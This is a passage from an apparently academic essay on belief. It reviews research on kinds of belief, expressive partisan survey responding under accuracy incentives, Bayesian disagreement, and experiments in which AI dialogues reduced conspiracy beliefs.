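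A shmelief looks like a second kind of belief. Levy would call it imagination that a person mistakes for belief, but Van Leeuwen also thinks credence is closer to imagination than to factual belief. Much of their disagreement is about how common such states are, and neither has counted them. A reviewer of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, pointed out that he gives no systematic evidence on how many religious people are make-believers and how many are true believers.

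The accounts lead to different expectations about the flat-earther:

| What he has | Shown photographs of a round Earth | Planning his flight | Drawing conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credence (Van Leeuwen) | Keeps the credence, but may lose it if he loses respect for the society's leader | Plans for a round Earth | Embroiders the theory, but does not use it to work out other facts |
| A reflective belief (Sperber) | Weighs them against his reasons for trusting his source | May ignore the belief, unless he has made it intuitive | Reasons from it cautiously |
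| A symbolic belief, in other people's eyes (Westra) | They expect him to explain the photographs away | They are not surprised if he plans for a round Earth | They expect him to share the society's other views |
| An insincere opinion (Levy) | Already accepts them | Plans for a round Earth | Draws none |
| A genuine belief (Levy) | May trust his own experts over the photographs | Allows more than a day | Suspects that airlines publish false distances |
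| A shmelief (Levy) | Treats them as clues to a cover-up | Probably plans for a round Earth | Plays with them, as in a game |

The flight plans are evidence against a genuine belief, but they fit a credence, a shmelief and a joke equally well. A scandal about the society's leader might reveal more. If he had faked his measurements, anyone who had relied on his word should become less confident, whatever kind of belief they had. Cruelty to his staff, however, would be no evidence about the shape of the Earth, so a member who gave up the theory because of it would look more like Van Leeuwen's believer.

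### How people describe other people's beliefs

In *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025) tested whether ordinary Americans distinguish between two kinds of believing when the content stays the same. In the first study, 383 adults each read one of eight short stories. In one pair, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a humanitarian organisation, and he does not accept it. In one version, Adam wants the truth and would accept strong evidence of John's guilt. In the other, he wants to be a loyal friend and would have trouble accepting John's guilt even if the evidence were strong. The other pairs used religious faith, a teacher's moral commitment to her students, and a person's wish to be true to herself.

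Participants then chose the most natural way to describe the character's state of mind. In the versions about loyalty or other values, the odds that they chose "believes" over "thinks" were about 2.4 times as high as in the versions about evidence. The odds were about 2.7 times as high for choosing "decided to believe" over "decided whether to believe", and about 1.7 times as high for saying that the character simply believed the claim rather than gave it some probability. Participants judged the characters about equally certain in both versions, so they were not using "believes" just to mean strong confidence.

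The second study, with 723 participants, tested the reverse inference. Two people told a survey company that they accepted the same claim, such as that there is alien life on Earth or that AI will never have human-like consciousness. One said "I believe" and the other "I think", or one stated the claim flatly and the other gave it a 98% chance. The researchers told participants that one person would change their mind if shown contrary evidence and the other would resist. Participants tended to pick the person who said "I think" or gave a probability as the one who would change their mind.

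In the third study, 740 people judged which of the two was more likely to have taken a given action. Some actions made sense only if the claim was true, such as anonymously donating $1,000 to scientists studying threats from aliens, while others were symbolic, such as becoming a spokesperson for alien enthusiasts. Participants thought the person who said "I believe" was more likely to do either, perhaps because that person seemed more certain, but the lead was smaller for the donation. The difference was about 0.6 to 0.9 points on a seven-point scale across the three kinds of wording.

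These studies show how people talk and what they expect of others, and those expectations could be wrong. The stories about Adam also varied loyalty and resistance to evidence together, so they cannot show how people would describe a loyal friend who would still follow the evidence. Vesga and colleagues regard the results as indirect support for a real difference between kinds of belief, since people probably track differences that help them predict behaviour. But a shared stereotype about people who say "I believe" would produce much the same answers.

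### Identity and evidence in people's own beliefs

Meyer and Knobe, in *Dimensions of Identity-Representing Belief* (2025), asked people about their own beliefs. They reasoned that if symbolic beliefs, which serve to express who the believer is, are a separate kind, then the features that splitters attribute to them should occur together. They turned these features into nine items for people to rate:

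- how important the belief is to them
- the emotions that surround it
- how far it is part of their identity
- how hard it is to imagine believing otherwise
- how much it matters to their reputation
- "intolerance of intolerance", another item about social identity
- whether they would say "I believe" and not "I think"
- whether they hold it without attaching a probability
- whether they would keep it in the face of contrary evidence

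Meyer and Knobe ran three studies and registered their analyses in advance. In the first, they asked some participants for a belief that was important to them and others for one that was not, and analysed the answers of 189 people. Important beliefs scored higher on every item except resistance to evidence, where the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). One of the planned checks had removed almost a fifth of the participants, and when Meyer and Knobe put them back in, this difference became significant too (p = 0.02).

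In the second study, 295 people each chose a belief that was not about themselves and rated it on all nine items. Meyer and Knobe used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities, called factors, that could explain why some answers rise and fall together. An item's "loading" measures how closely it follows a factor, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Eight of the nine items followed a single factor, which Meyer and Knobe call symbolicness, with loadings from 0.39 for saying "I believe" to 0.75 for importance. The ninth, resistance to evidence, had a loading of only 0.14, so symbolicness accounted for about 2% of the variation in it, and even that could have been chance.

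The planned analysis had indicated two factors, but Meyer and Knobe settled on one because the two were closely correlated (0.62) and covered the same eight items. Resistance to evidence belonged to neither factor, so this choice doesn't affect the main result.

The distribution of symbolicness scores had a single peak, and a statistical test found no sign of a second. If there were two separate kinds of belief, one might expect many high scores, many low scores and few in between. The result fits a continuum better than a sharp division, but it does not rule out two overlapping kinds. The distribution of adult heights, for example, also has a single peak, although men and women differ on average. Van Leeuwen could also accept some intermediate cases, since he describes factual belief and credence as clusters with other attitudes scattered between them.

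The third study, with 287 participants, added seven items about whether a belief is subjective, such as whether there is any fact of the matter, whether anyone could prove the belief, and whether it depends on personal feelings. These items formed a second factor. Resistance to evidence loaded on this factor, though not strongly (0.31), and hardly at all on symbolicness (0.07). The two factors were not significantly correlated (r = 0.08), so how far a belief expressed someone's identity was almost unrelated to how far they reported that it tracked facts.

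Two of the participants' beliefs illustrate that a belief can be subjective without being tied to identity, or the reverse. "Silver is more beautiful than gold" scored as subjective, but few people would build their identity around it. "Global warming is human-caused" scored high on symbolicness, but the person who named it apparently regarded it as a matter of fact. Meyer and Knobe compare beliefs to winter coats, which can be both warm and stylish. Hanson had made a similar comparison to clothes in 1997.

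### From "part of who they are" to "they ignore evidence"

A correlation of 0.08 gives very little support to the common argument that someone doesn't care whether a belief is true because they identify with it. If the two sets of scores follow a normal distribution, a belief in the top half for symbolicness has a 52% to 53% chance of also being in the top half for subjectivity, compared with 50% for a belief picked at random. Allowing for sampling error, the true correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.19, but the chance would still be only about 56%.

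People can be as careless about beliefs that do not matter to them as about beliefs tied to their identity, so a belief is not well founded merely because it has nothing to do with the holder's identity.

All of this evidence is self-reported. Meyer and Knobe think participants can probably report accurately whether a belief is important to them, but may be unaware or biased when they judge their own response to evidence. If people who identify with a belief resist evidence more, and also overrate their open-mindedness more, the two effects could cancel out and leave a correlation near zero despite a real connection. Resistance to evidence was measured with a single item, and single items tend to be noisy, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. It is also unclear how someone should answer if evidence would change their mind but they have no way of getting any.

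Meyer and Knobe suggest comparing people's ratings with those of third parties. This would help only if the third parties had watched those people respond to evidence. Participants in the studies by Vesga and colleagues already expected people who said "I believe" to be less open to evidence, and third parties who share that expectation might rate people accordingly, whether or not it is correct.

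A better test would measure what people do. Researchers could ask participants to state a belief and how probable they think it is, show them evidence against it, and ask for the probability again. If identity makes people ignore evidence, those who call the belief part of who they are should change their probability less. Researchers would also need to ask whom participants trust on the subject, because on Levy's account someone who defers to experts may have a good reason not to change it.

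## What happens to partisan beliefs when accuracy is paid for

Survey respondents usually gain nothing by being right and lose nothing by being wrong. *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2013) cites a 2010 poll in which 45% of Republicans said that Barack Obama was born abroad, compared with 8% of Democrats. Perhaps all of those Republicans believed it, but some may just have wanted to say something hostile about Obama. Political scientists call it expressive responding when people answer a survey question to support their side rather than to report what they think is true.

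Hanson's comparison of beliefs to clothes implies that paying people for accuracy should bring their answers closer to the evidence. To test this, researchers ask factual questions on which Democrats and Republicans tend to disagree, and offer a randomly chosen group money for right answers. Random assignment should give the paid and unpaid groups the same knowledge and loyalties on average, so if the parties disagree less in the paid group, the money is the likely reason.

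### A model of the survey respondent

Bullock and colleagues model a Democrat who has to choose between an answer that flatters her party and one that flatters the Republicans. She thinks the Democratic answer is right with probability p. She likes to be honest, so each answer is worth more to her the more likely she thinks it is to be true. She also gets a benefit c from cheering for her party, and she may get a payment I if her answer is right. The Democratic answer is then worth (1 + I)p + c to her, and the Republican answer is worth (1 + I)(1 − p). She gives the Democratic answer whenever

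c ≥ (1 + I)(1 − 2p)

Suppose a Democrat thinks the Democratic answer has only a 30% chance of being right. She will still give it if c is at least 0.4 without payment, or at least 0.8 with a payment of 1. If her c is 0.6, a payment of 1 will therefore change her answer from the Democratic one to the Republican one.

If a partisan has no idea which of two answers is right, each has a 50% chance of winning her the payment. She can't improve that chance by switching, however large the payment is, so she may as well give the answer that favors her party. A gap between the parties' answers that remains when accuracy is paid for therefore need not reflect sincere disagreement, because some of it can come from people who know they don't have the answer.

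Researchers can get these people to answer honestly by also paying for "don't know". In Bullock and colleagues' example, a right answer earns 1, and "don't know" is worth 1.25 in total (0.75 in money and 0.5 in the satisfaction of being honest). For a Democrat with p = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the party's answer is worth 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.1, so she admits that she doesn't know.

### Small payments and smaller gaps

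Bullock and colleagues ran their first experiment in an online survey in October 2008, with 419 Democrats and Republicans. Participants had 20 seconds to answer each question, on subjects such as casualties in Iraq and the economy under George W. Bush. In the paid group, each right answer earned an extra entry, worth about 17 cents, in a draw for a $200 gift certificate. The researchers scored answers from 0 for the most Republican to 1 for the most Democratic. On eight questions, the parties differed by an average of 0.118 without payment and 0.053 with it, a fall of 55%. The researchers had picked those eight because Democrats and Republicans in the unpaid group disagreed on them. This probably exaggerates the fall a little, because some of that disagreement will have been due to chance.

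Their 2012 experiment mostly avoided this problem, because they picked the questions using answers that people gave before anyone mentioned payment. It had 795 partisans, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. One group was unpaid, one earned between 10 cents and $1 for each right answer, and one could also earn a smaller sum by choosing "don't know". The average gap between the parties was 0.145 in the unpaid group, 0.058 (60% lower) in the group paid only for right answers, and 0.028 (80% lower) in the group also paid for "don't know". On a question about how unemployment changed under Bush, these averages correspond to disagreements of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 percentage points.

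About 48% of the answers in the last group were "don't know". Participants answered by placing a band on a scale, and the band covered a fifth of the range. Some were paid a fifth as much for "don't know" as for a right answer, and 46% of their answers were still "don't know". Anyone in that position who thought one part of the scale had better than a one in five chance of being right would have earned more on average by guessing. Some people may have preferred a certain payment to a gamble, but it seems that many had almost no idea of the answer.

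Malka and Adelman (2022), in *Expressive Survey Responding*, object that the unpaid group had no "don't know" option, and that Bullock and colleagues gave every "don't know" the same neutral score. If Democrats and Republicans chose "don't know" equally often, the neutral scores alone would shrink the gap by 48%, from 0.058 to 0.030, which is almost exactly the last part of the fall that Bullock and colleagues found. So the people who still gave an answer disagreed about as much as before. Bullock and colleagues think that people who took the money for "don't know" would otherwise have given their party's answer. If so, those who still answered should have disagreed less, and there is little sign that they did.

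In *You Cannot be Serious*, Prior, Sood and Khanna (2013) asked national samples about matters such as unemployment, the federal debt and the price of gas. In 2004 they offered some of 618 people $1 for each right answer. In 2008 they offered some of 1,511 people $2 and gave others only a message saying that it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Payment cut the difference between the parties' answers roughly in half in both years, and the message worked about as well.

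The success of the message is hard to explain by stakes, since people who ignored it lost nothing. Perhaps people took it to mean that the researchers wanted facts and not opinions. But Bullock and colleagues also tried a plain appeal for accuracy, and Malka and Adelman report that it made no clear difference.

Prior and colleagues also varied whether the questions mentioned President Bush. Democrats were 16 percentage points more likely than Republicans to overstate economic problems when the question didn't name him, and incentives reduced this gap to 5 points. When the question named him, the gap started at 22 points and fell only to 16. According to Malka and Adelman, in the version published in 2015 incentives made no difference when the question named Bush. Small incentives therefore seem to work much less well once people notice that a question is political.

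### Lying, congenial inference and pleasing the researcher

Paying for accuracy can shrink the partisan gap in answers because people stop lying for their side or because they think harder. Bullock and Lenz (2019), in *Partisan Bias in Surveys*, give the example of a Republican asked whether unemployment fell under Obama. If he knows that it fell and says that it rose, he is lying. If he isn't sure, he may search his memory in a way that turns up mostly bad news about Obama, or fall back on the rule that Democrats manage the economy badly. Either way, he is making a congenial inference, a sincere guess that favours his side. Payment might lead him to remember that his sister found a job quickly, and so to change his mind.

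The rule about Democrats could even be his honest best guess. Someone who doesn't know the numbers but thinks one party usually governs well has reason to expect good figures when it is in office. Bullock and Lenz therefore warn that wanting to be accurate can itself lead people to give a partisan answer.

People might also give whatever answer they think the researcher will count as correct. A Republican who assumes that political scientists are liberals could give liberal answers he doesn't believe in order to earn money. If this were common, payment should narrow the partisan gap most when the right answer favours Democrats. Bullock and Lenz looked at seven questions with answers that clearly favoured one party, taken from the experiments by Bullock and colleagues. Payment reduced the gap by 12 points when the right answer favoured Republicans and by 7 points when it favoured Democrats.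 This is the opposite of what we would expect if the explanation were right, though seven questions are not many.

Lying is easiest to establish when everybody can see the right answer. Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of the crowds at Obama's 2009 inauguration and Trump's in 2017, and asked which had more people in it. The labels did not say whose crowd was whose, and Obama's was obviously larger. Bullock and Lenz report that 15% of Trump voters picked the wrong photograph, compared with 2% of Clinton voters. Since people could see both pictures and didn't have to remember or infer anything, the most likely explanation is that this minority of Trump voters recognised the pictures and lied for their side.

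If most of a partisan gap came from people who knew the truth and hid it, paying for accuracy should also make answers more accurate. The evidence for this is weak. Prior and colleagues found an improvement in 2004 but not in 2008, and Malka and Adelman report that Bullock and colleagues found none.

In *Less Partisan but No More Competent* (2025), Graham and Yair suggest why people could stop lying without becoming more accurate. They asked people in the United States and Israel whether statements such as "The Earth is warmer today than it was 100 years ago" were facts or opinions. People tend to call a statement a fact when they agree with it. Graham and Yair suspected that many were actually reporting whether they agreed, much as a diner who had terrible service may give the food a low rating. So they let some participants say what they thought of each statement before classifying it,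 without paying anyone for correct answers.

Graham and Yair ran four surveys with 10,614 people in total. Letting people answer the unasked question reduced the gap between political opponents in all four, and the reduction was statistically significant in three. Graham and Yair estimate that expressive responding had inflated the gaps by 50–60% in the United States and about 30% in Israel. Yet people classified the statements no more accurately. They think that some participants had known the right answer but given a wrong partisan one, while others hadn't known and had given a partisan answer that happened to be right, so the gains and losses in accuracy roughly cancelled out when both groups stopped.

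### Evidence from the second Trump presidency

Asking people to predict official figures, rather than asking about the past, stops them from looking up the answer. Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, asked Americans to forecast inflation over the next year. They surveyed 1,000 people in September 2024, before the presidential election, and 1,017 in March 2025, after Trump had taken office. About half of the first group took part again. Some participants were promised a flat $4, to be paid a year later. Others could earn up to $10, depending on how close their forecast came to the official figure.

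Without the accuracy payment, supporters of whichever party was out of power expected higher inflation. In September, Republicans expected 7.3% on average and Democrats 2.1%. In March, Democrats expected 14.9% and Republicans expected prices to fall by 1.6%. With the payment, Democrats in March expected 6.3% on average and Republicans expected prices to fall by 0.6%.

Rholes and Wabitsch conclude that paying for accuracy cut the partisan gap in inflation forecasts by about 70%. The figure measures how far, on average, one party's forecasts would have to move to match the other's distribution. That distance fell by 75% in September and 66% in March. Extreme forecasts, such as 50% inflation, strongly affect this measure, so part of the fall reflects fewer such answers. The gap between the party medians, which a few extreme answers barely affect, fell by a little under 40% in March, from 3.2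 points to 2.0. The median Democrat expected 5% inflation without the payment and 4% with it, while the median Republican expected 1.8% without it and 2% with it.

Rholes and Wabitsch attribute most of the partisan disagreement to "cheap talk", meaning that people report forecasts they do not hold because they lose nothing by doing so. But payment also affected independents, whose average inflation forecast in September was 8.4% without payment and 3.4% with it. Some of them were probably answering carelessly, and partisans can be careless too. In March, payment hardly changed the independents' answers but lowered the Democrats' average by more than half. Carelessness alone would not explain why the biggest effect moved from one party to the other after the presidency did.

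Matthew Graham got a very different result a few weeks later. *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (Dolan, 2025) reports that Graham surveyed more than 2,800 Americans in April and May 2025 and asked them to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation. Some could earn $2 for a correct prediction. Republicans were more optimistic than Democrats by 0.44 standard deviations without the payment and by 0.38 with it, a drop that could easily be due to chance. When Graham counted only whether people expected things to improve, stay the same or get worse, the gap did not shrink at all.

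The people in Graham's paid group tried harder. They spent longer on the questions and were more likely to leave the survey page, apparently to look for information. The thoughts they wrote down before answering were about as partisan as those of the unpaid group. This counts against both lying and congenial inference, since neither more effort nor a reason to be honest brought the parties much closer together. Graham concludes that the gap was mostly genuine, though he does not rule out a small effect.

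Both studies recruited people through the survey platform Prolific and asked about the future, so it is not obvious why they disagree. Rholes and Wabitsch offered more money and rewarded close forecasts, whereas Graham paid nothing for a near miss. How much weight extreme answers get may matter more. Payment had a very large effect on the measure that gives them the most weight, a moderate effect on the median, and none when Graham ignored the size of people's answers. Payment may stop people from exaggerating how bad things will be without changing whether they think things will get worse.

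Democrats and Republicans could also have had sincere reasons to disagree about inflation in 2025. Consumers mentioned tariffs and Trump when Binder, Couture and Smit asked what came to mind about future inflation. People who disagree about whether tariffs raise prices will forecast different rates even if they care much more about accuracy than party loyalty.

In a 2026 review, Graham also reanalysed 44 studies from 25 articles. According to *Partisan 'Cheerleading' Accounts For About a Quarter of Survey Bias*, a summary of the review, methods for discouraging expressive responding reduced partisan gaps by about 25% on average, less than half the reduction Bullock and colleagues found. Many of the methods were weaker than payment, so the average may understate how much expressive responding there is. Graham found no evidence that the effect is larger among people with stronger party identities,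 which is surprising if people give these answers out of party loyalty.

### Rumours and interchangeable facts

The early experiments mostly asked about statistics that few people have strong opinions on. Malka and Adelman argue that payment narrows the gap between the parties less on subjects they fight about. They describe a study by Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar with questions such as whether millions of people voted illegally in 2016. The parties were mostly 30 to 50 points apart, and payment reduced the gaps by about a third. When Peterson and Iyengar asked about COVID-19, neither 25 cents nor $1 made any difference. If some people in these studies didn't believe their paid answers and gave them only because they thought the researchers wanted them, even less of the original gap came from lying.

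Adam Berinsky found almost no insincerity among people who endorsed the rumour that Obama was a Muslim. Bullock and Lenz report that 44% of Republicans in his ordinary survey endorsed it. Berinsky told another group that they could finish the survey five minutes early if they denied the rumour, and 42% still endorsed it. It is hard to know how much people value five minutes, but in an earlier face-to-face survey people gave up nearly $5 to save eight minutes. If Berinsky's participants valued their time similarly, five minutes was worth more to them than Bullock and colleagues paid for any single answer.

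Berinsky also used a method that lets people admit to a belief without revealing that they hold it. People in one group see a list of statements and say only how many they believe. Another group sees the same list with "I believe Barack Obama is a Muslim" added. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates how many people believe the added statement. He estimated that 37% of Republicans believed it, which suggests that about 7% were lying when they endorsed the rumour openly. Such estimates are imprecise, and Bullock and Lenz point out that they can hide lying, because people who claim to believe the rumour only when others can see their answer may offset people who admit to believing it only when others can't.

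Malka and Adelman also question whether it would matter if people were lying. They think party loyalty comes first and people use factual claims to justify it, so someone who finds one claim awkward to defend can switch to another and remain just as loyal. For example, when the political scientist Martin Bisgaard gave partisans economic news that was bad for their side, they often accepted it but changed their minds about whether the government was responsible. In a study by Kabir Khanna and Gaurav Sood, people who correctly read a table of data that went against their views then dismissed it as not credible.

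On this view, someone who abandons a party's claim for a dollar in a private survey has given up very little. Malka and Adelman suggest that the paid answer may be the less meaningful one, because the same person would face much greater social consequences for saying it among friends. They cite Bullock and colleagues, who found that among unpaid participants, answers one standard deviation more Democratic went with a 22-point higher chance of intending to vote for Obama in 2008. Among paid participants, the difference was only 13 points. Malka and Adelman take this to mean that unpaid answers are a better guide to the loyalties that people act on.

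That seems right, but it does not make unpaid answers a better measure of belief. Asking people which party they support would predict their votes even better, but it would not show what they think happened to unemployment. A simpler explanation fits the finding: unpaid answers reflect a good deal of party loyalty, and payment removes some of it.

If people can swap one factual claim for another to justify the same loyalty, experiments that pay for accuracy on one claim at a time will tend to underestimate how much people's beliefs depend on their loyalties. A Republican who is paid for accuracy can say that unemployment fell under a Democratic president and then decide that the new jobs have low wages. To detect this, researchers would have to pay for accuracy on all the claims that could justify the same loyalty, including claims about who deserves credit for the fall in unemployment.

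### Insincere answers and crony beliefs

Crony beliefs, as Simler defines them, are sincere. Someone who has one should express it even in an anonymous survey, and should have no better answer when money depends on being right. So a claim that people drop for 17 cents may never have been a belief. The Trump voters who picked the smaller crowd as the larger one were almost certainly lying, and many of those who took money for saying "don't know" had no belief about the answer.

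Answers that people still give when paid to be accurate, such as the rumour about Obama's religion or the forecasts in Graham's panel, are better candidates for crony beliefs. But people would also keep giving answers based on good evidence or honest mistakes. Payment can help show that people mean what they say, but not that they came to believe it for social reasons.

Congenial inference, or guessing in favour of one's party, would fit the theory of crony beliefs better than lying does. People who guess this way believe their answer, at least for the moment, and might have reached a different one if more had depended on it, as one would expect if people trade accuracy against social reward. In the model of Bullock and colleagues, payment changes only what partisans say, not what they believe. Both processes can narrow the partisan gap by the same amount, and most of the payment experiments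 cannot distinguish between them.

The timing of the payment also matters. A reward that people learn about a minute before the question can change a guess they make on the spot, but not which newspapers they have read for the past ten years. The debaters who persuaded themselves of their assigned side likewise learned the size of their prize too late. So even if a gap survives a last-minute payment, people might have formed different beliefs had they expected all along to bear the consequences of their mistakes.

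An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews comes closer to the situation of a real voter. It paid some people if their own answer to a political question was right, and others only if a majority of their group answered correctly. Malka and Adelman report that the gap between the parties' supporters was about 5 percentage points when people answered for themselves and about 13 points when they voted. Caplan would predict this pattern, since a person who is unlikely to decide the result loses almost nothing by indulging a bias. The gap does not show whether the voters believed their answers or were only showing support for their party.

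All of these experiments changed the reward for accuracy or made it easier to be honest, but none changed how a participant's friends would react to the answer. When payment shrinks a partisan gap, people have given up something they valued less than the money, but that could be the pleasure of insulting a president, the comfort of thinking well of their own side, or the effort saved by not thinking hard.

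## Rival explanations, and what a social motive proves

Members of a group can share a belief even when nobody rewards them for it. If everyone in a town reads the same local newspaper, and it reports that a factory is poisoning the river, most of them will believe it. The belief would be common in the town and rare elsewhere, just as it would be if people used it to show that they belonged. But they would go on believing it even if none of their neighbours cared what they thought.

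### Trust in bad sources

Levy (2022), in *Bad Beliefs*, argues that this is how most people come to reject climate science, evolution or vaccines. He calls a belief "bad" if it conflicts with what the relevant experts think and the person holds it even though the evidence, or the experts' opinion, is widely available. Such a belief could still be true if the evidence as a whole were misleading. Levy compares people with bad beliefs to a tourist who correctly reads a map from the tourist office but gets lost because pranksters have altered it. He had started writing a book that blamed bad beliefs on failures of rationality, but changed his mind during the COVID-19 lockdowns.

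His argument starts from how little anyone can check. Even scientists rely on other people for almost everything outside their own specialty, so everyone has to decide whom to trust. In a later article, *It's Our Epistemic Environment, Not Our Attitude Toward Truth, That Matters* (2023), Levy says people look at whether an informant has been right before, has expertise, agrees with most other people, and shares their values. Checking for shared values makes sense because someone who does not wish you well may mislead you.

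American conservatives trust science and universities less than other Americans do, and associate both with the left. Levy thinks this association is increasingly accurate. Conservatives therefore look for apparent experts who share their values, and some of these tell them that climate change is a hoax. Liberals who accept climate science cannot check the climate models either. On Levy's account, both groups follow the same reasonable procedure, but the liberals are lucky to have better sources.

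One difficulty is that people may choose their sources for social reasons. *On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) describes people who decide which sources to trust by whether the sources agree with them. Similarly, a man might stop reading a newspaper because his friends sneer at it. Ten years later, his beliefs would follow from the sources he trusts, as Levy says, but he would trust those sources because of his friends.

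The two explanations differ on what would change his mind. If Levy is right, it should change quickly when the sources he trusts change their message, even if his friends stay the same. If he believes what his friends reward, it should change when he makes new friends, even if he keeps reading the same things. These predictions are hard to test outside an experiment, because people who change their friends usually change what they read as well.

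### How the same evidence can drive people apart

People can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence without any bias in their reasoning. According to Bayes' rule, a person who sees new evidence should multiply their earlier odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

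Suppose Anna and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that a chemical in their drinking water is dangerous. University scientists report that it is dangerous, and the manufacturer's laboratory reports that it is safe. Anna trusts the scientists. She thinks they would report a danger with probability 0.9 if there were one and 0.1 if there were not. She thinks the manufacturer would be almost as likely to call the chemical safe if it were dangerous (0.8) as if it were safe (0.9). Ben trusts the manufacturer as much as Anna trusts the scientists, and thinks the scientists would be almost as likely to report a danger if there were none, because they want more regulation.

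| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger at the start | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Effect of the scientists' report | × 0.9/0.1 = 9 | × 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 |
| Effect of the company's report | × 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 | × 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 |
| Odds of danger at the end | 8 to 1 | 1 to 8 |
| Probability of danger at the end | 89% | 11% |

Anna and Ben started with the same belief, read the same two reports and applied the same rule correctly, but ended up 78 percentage points apart. Neither gained anything from other people for their conclusion.

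Different starting beliefs have a weaker effect. If two people trust a report equally, it moves both in the same direction, though the gap between them can still grow for a while. Suppose Carla starts at 10% and Dan at 1%, and both learn something nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Carla will rise to 50% and Dan to only about 8%. With enough evidence that both trust, they would agree.

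Researchers who see two groups' beliefs move apart therefore cannot infer that either group is biased. Hill (2017) points out in *Learning Together Slowly* that suitable assumptions about how people interpret evidence can reconcile any pattern of learning with Bayes' rule. This is a problem for Levy too, because researchers can describe almost any stubbornness as rational distrust if they don't measure how much people trust a source and whether those people have good reason to.

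### Learning political facts

Hill avoided this problem by telling people exactly how reliable the evidence was. In 2015 he recruited 990 Americans online and had each judge two political statements. One was that median household income, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than 4% between 2009 and 2012, while Obama was president. Participants first gave the probability that a statement was true. In each of the next four rounds, a computer told them it was true or false, and they knew that each message had a 75% chance of being right. They could win 10 cents a round, and reporting what they really thought gave them the best chance of winning.

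Under Bayes' rule, each "true" message should triple the odds that a statement is true, and each "false" message should divide them by three. On a logarithmic scale, participants responded 73% as strongly as the rule requires. They responded 106% as strongly when the message agreed with their first answer, which Hill could not distinguish from a perfect response, and 59% as strongly when it disagreed. In about a quarter of cases, people never changed their answer to a statement.

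So people were slow to learn and somewhat biased, but they still moved towards the truth. The statement about incomes under Obama is true. At first, Republicans gave it a 63% chance of being true on average, and Democrats gave it 50%. After four messages, the averages were 74% and 70%. Supporters of both parties moved in the right direction on all six political statements that Hill used. They were also no more biased than independents who had given similar first answers, which suggests that people were attached to their own first answer and not especially to their party.

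The computer was nonpartisan, though, and participants did not have to decide whether to trust it. Hill's experiment therefore left out the choice of sources, which is where Levy thinks people go wrong. Participants also answered in private, so their friends could not react. The experiment shows that people can learn uncomfortable political facts fairly well, but they may not do so in ordinary life.

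In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) tested more directly whether people believe an answer more readily when they would gain from its being true. Participants saw evidence that several explanations could account for, and in some rounds they would earn more money if one answer was true than if another was. Most participants weighed all the explanations, as Bayes' rule requires, and the extra money hardly affected their beliefs. A substantial minority picked whichever explanation fitted best, and their beliefs shifted by about 8 percentage points towards the answer they preferred. Because the reward was money, the experiment leaves open whether approval works in the same way. The results do suggest that an average can hide a large difference between people prone to motivated belief and people who are not.

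### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are one of Simler's leading examples of crony beliefs. Many psychologists doubted that evidence alone could do much to change them. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this by having 2,190 believers discuss a theory with an AI system, which answered each person's reasons with evidence. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later.

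*Just the Facts* (November 2026), by the same researchers, reports two further experiments with 2,193 people in total. Participants described a conspiracy theory that they found convincing, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with the AI. Confidence started at about 80 and fell by 10.9 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second, compared with 1.4 among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. In the second experiment, 23% of those who had started on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side.

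The researchers also varied the conversation to see why it worked, and most of the effect seems to have come from the evidence. When they told the AI to persuade people without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and emotional appeals, and confidence fell by only 3.8 points. Warning people that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate, although the experiment could detect only large differences. A single written message tailored to the person had about 79% of the effect of a whole conversation.

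A separate team has now found the effect too. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) studied belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19. Participants' confidence in the theories fell by about 7 points when they knew they were talking to an AI, and by nearly twice as much when they thought they were talking to a person. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had found that the conversations worked about equally well either way. The two studies' results differ on whether people respond better to a human, but in neither does the effect depend on special respect for machines.

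Members of the original team have extended the method to subjects closer to people's political and religious identities. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* (Rabb, Levontin and colleagues) reports that the conversations reduced belief in antisemitic theories, and *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues) reports that they reduced inaccurate beliefs about stolen elections.

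*Just the Facts* reports the measurement most relevant to Simler's theory. Participants said how many of their friends and family agreed with the conspiracy theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation still lowered confidence by 7.3 points more than a conversation about something unrelated did, compared with about 13 points among all participants. The trend towards a smaller drop with more agreement was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it, but the data are also consistent with a sizeable effect of friends. Agreement among friends is also an imperfect measure of social reward, because friends who agree may simply watch the same videos.

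These could still have been crony beliefs, even though people gave them up when they saw good evidence. In the simple model of the trade-off, where b = p + s/(2k), evidence that lowers p by 0.15 also lowers the belief b by 0.15, however large the social reward s is. A crony belief can therefore respond to evidence and still be higher than the evidence warrants. Williams's rationalisation constraint suggests something similar. If people need plausible reasons to believe what their friends approve of, an AI that refutes those reasons makes the belief harder to keep.

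The model predicts that some people will hardly move, because a reward large enough to push b past 1 makes them certain, and modest evidence will leave them certain. In the experiments, though, confidence fell even among the fifth of participants who had been most confident. The results therefore count strongly against the idea that conspiracy believers ignore evidence, and more weakly against the idea that approval had helped to convince them. The conversations were also private, so participants who changed their minds did not have to tell friends or family.

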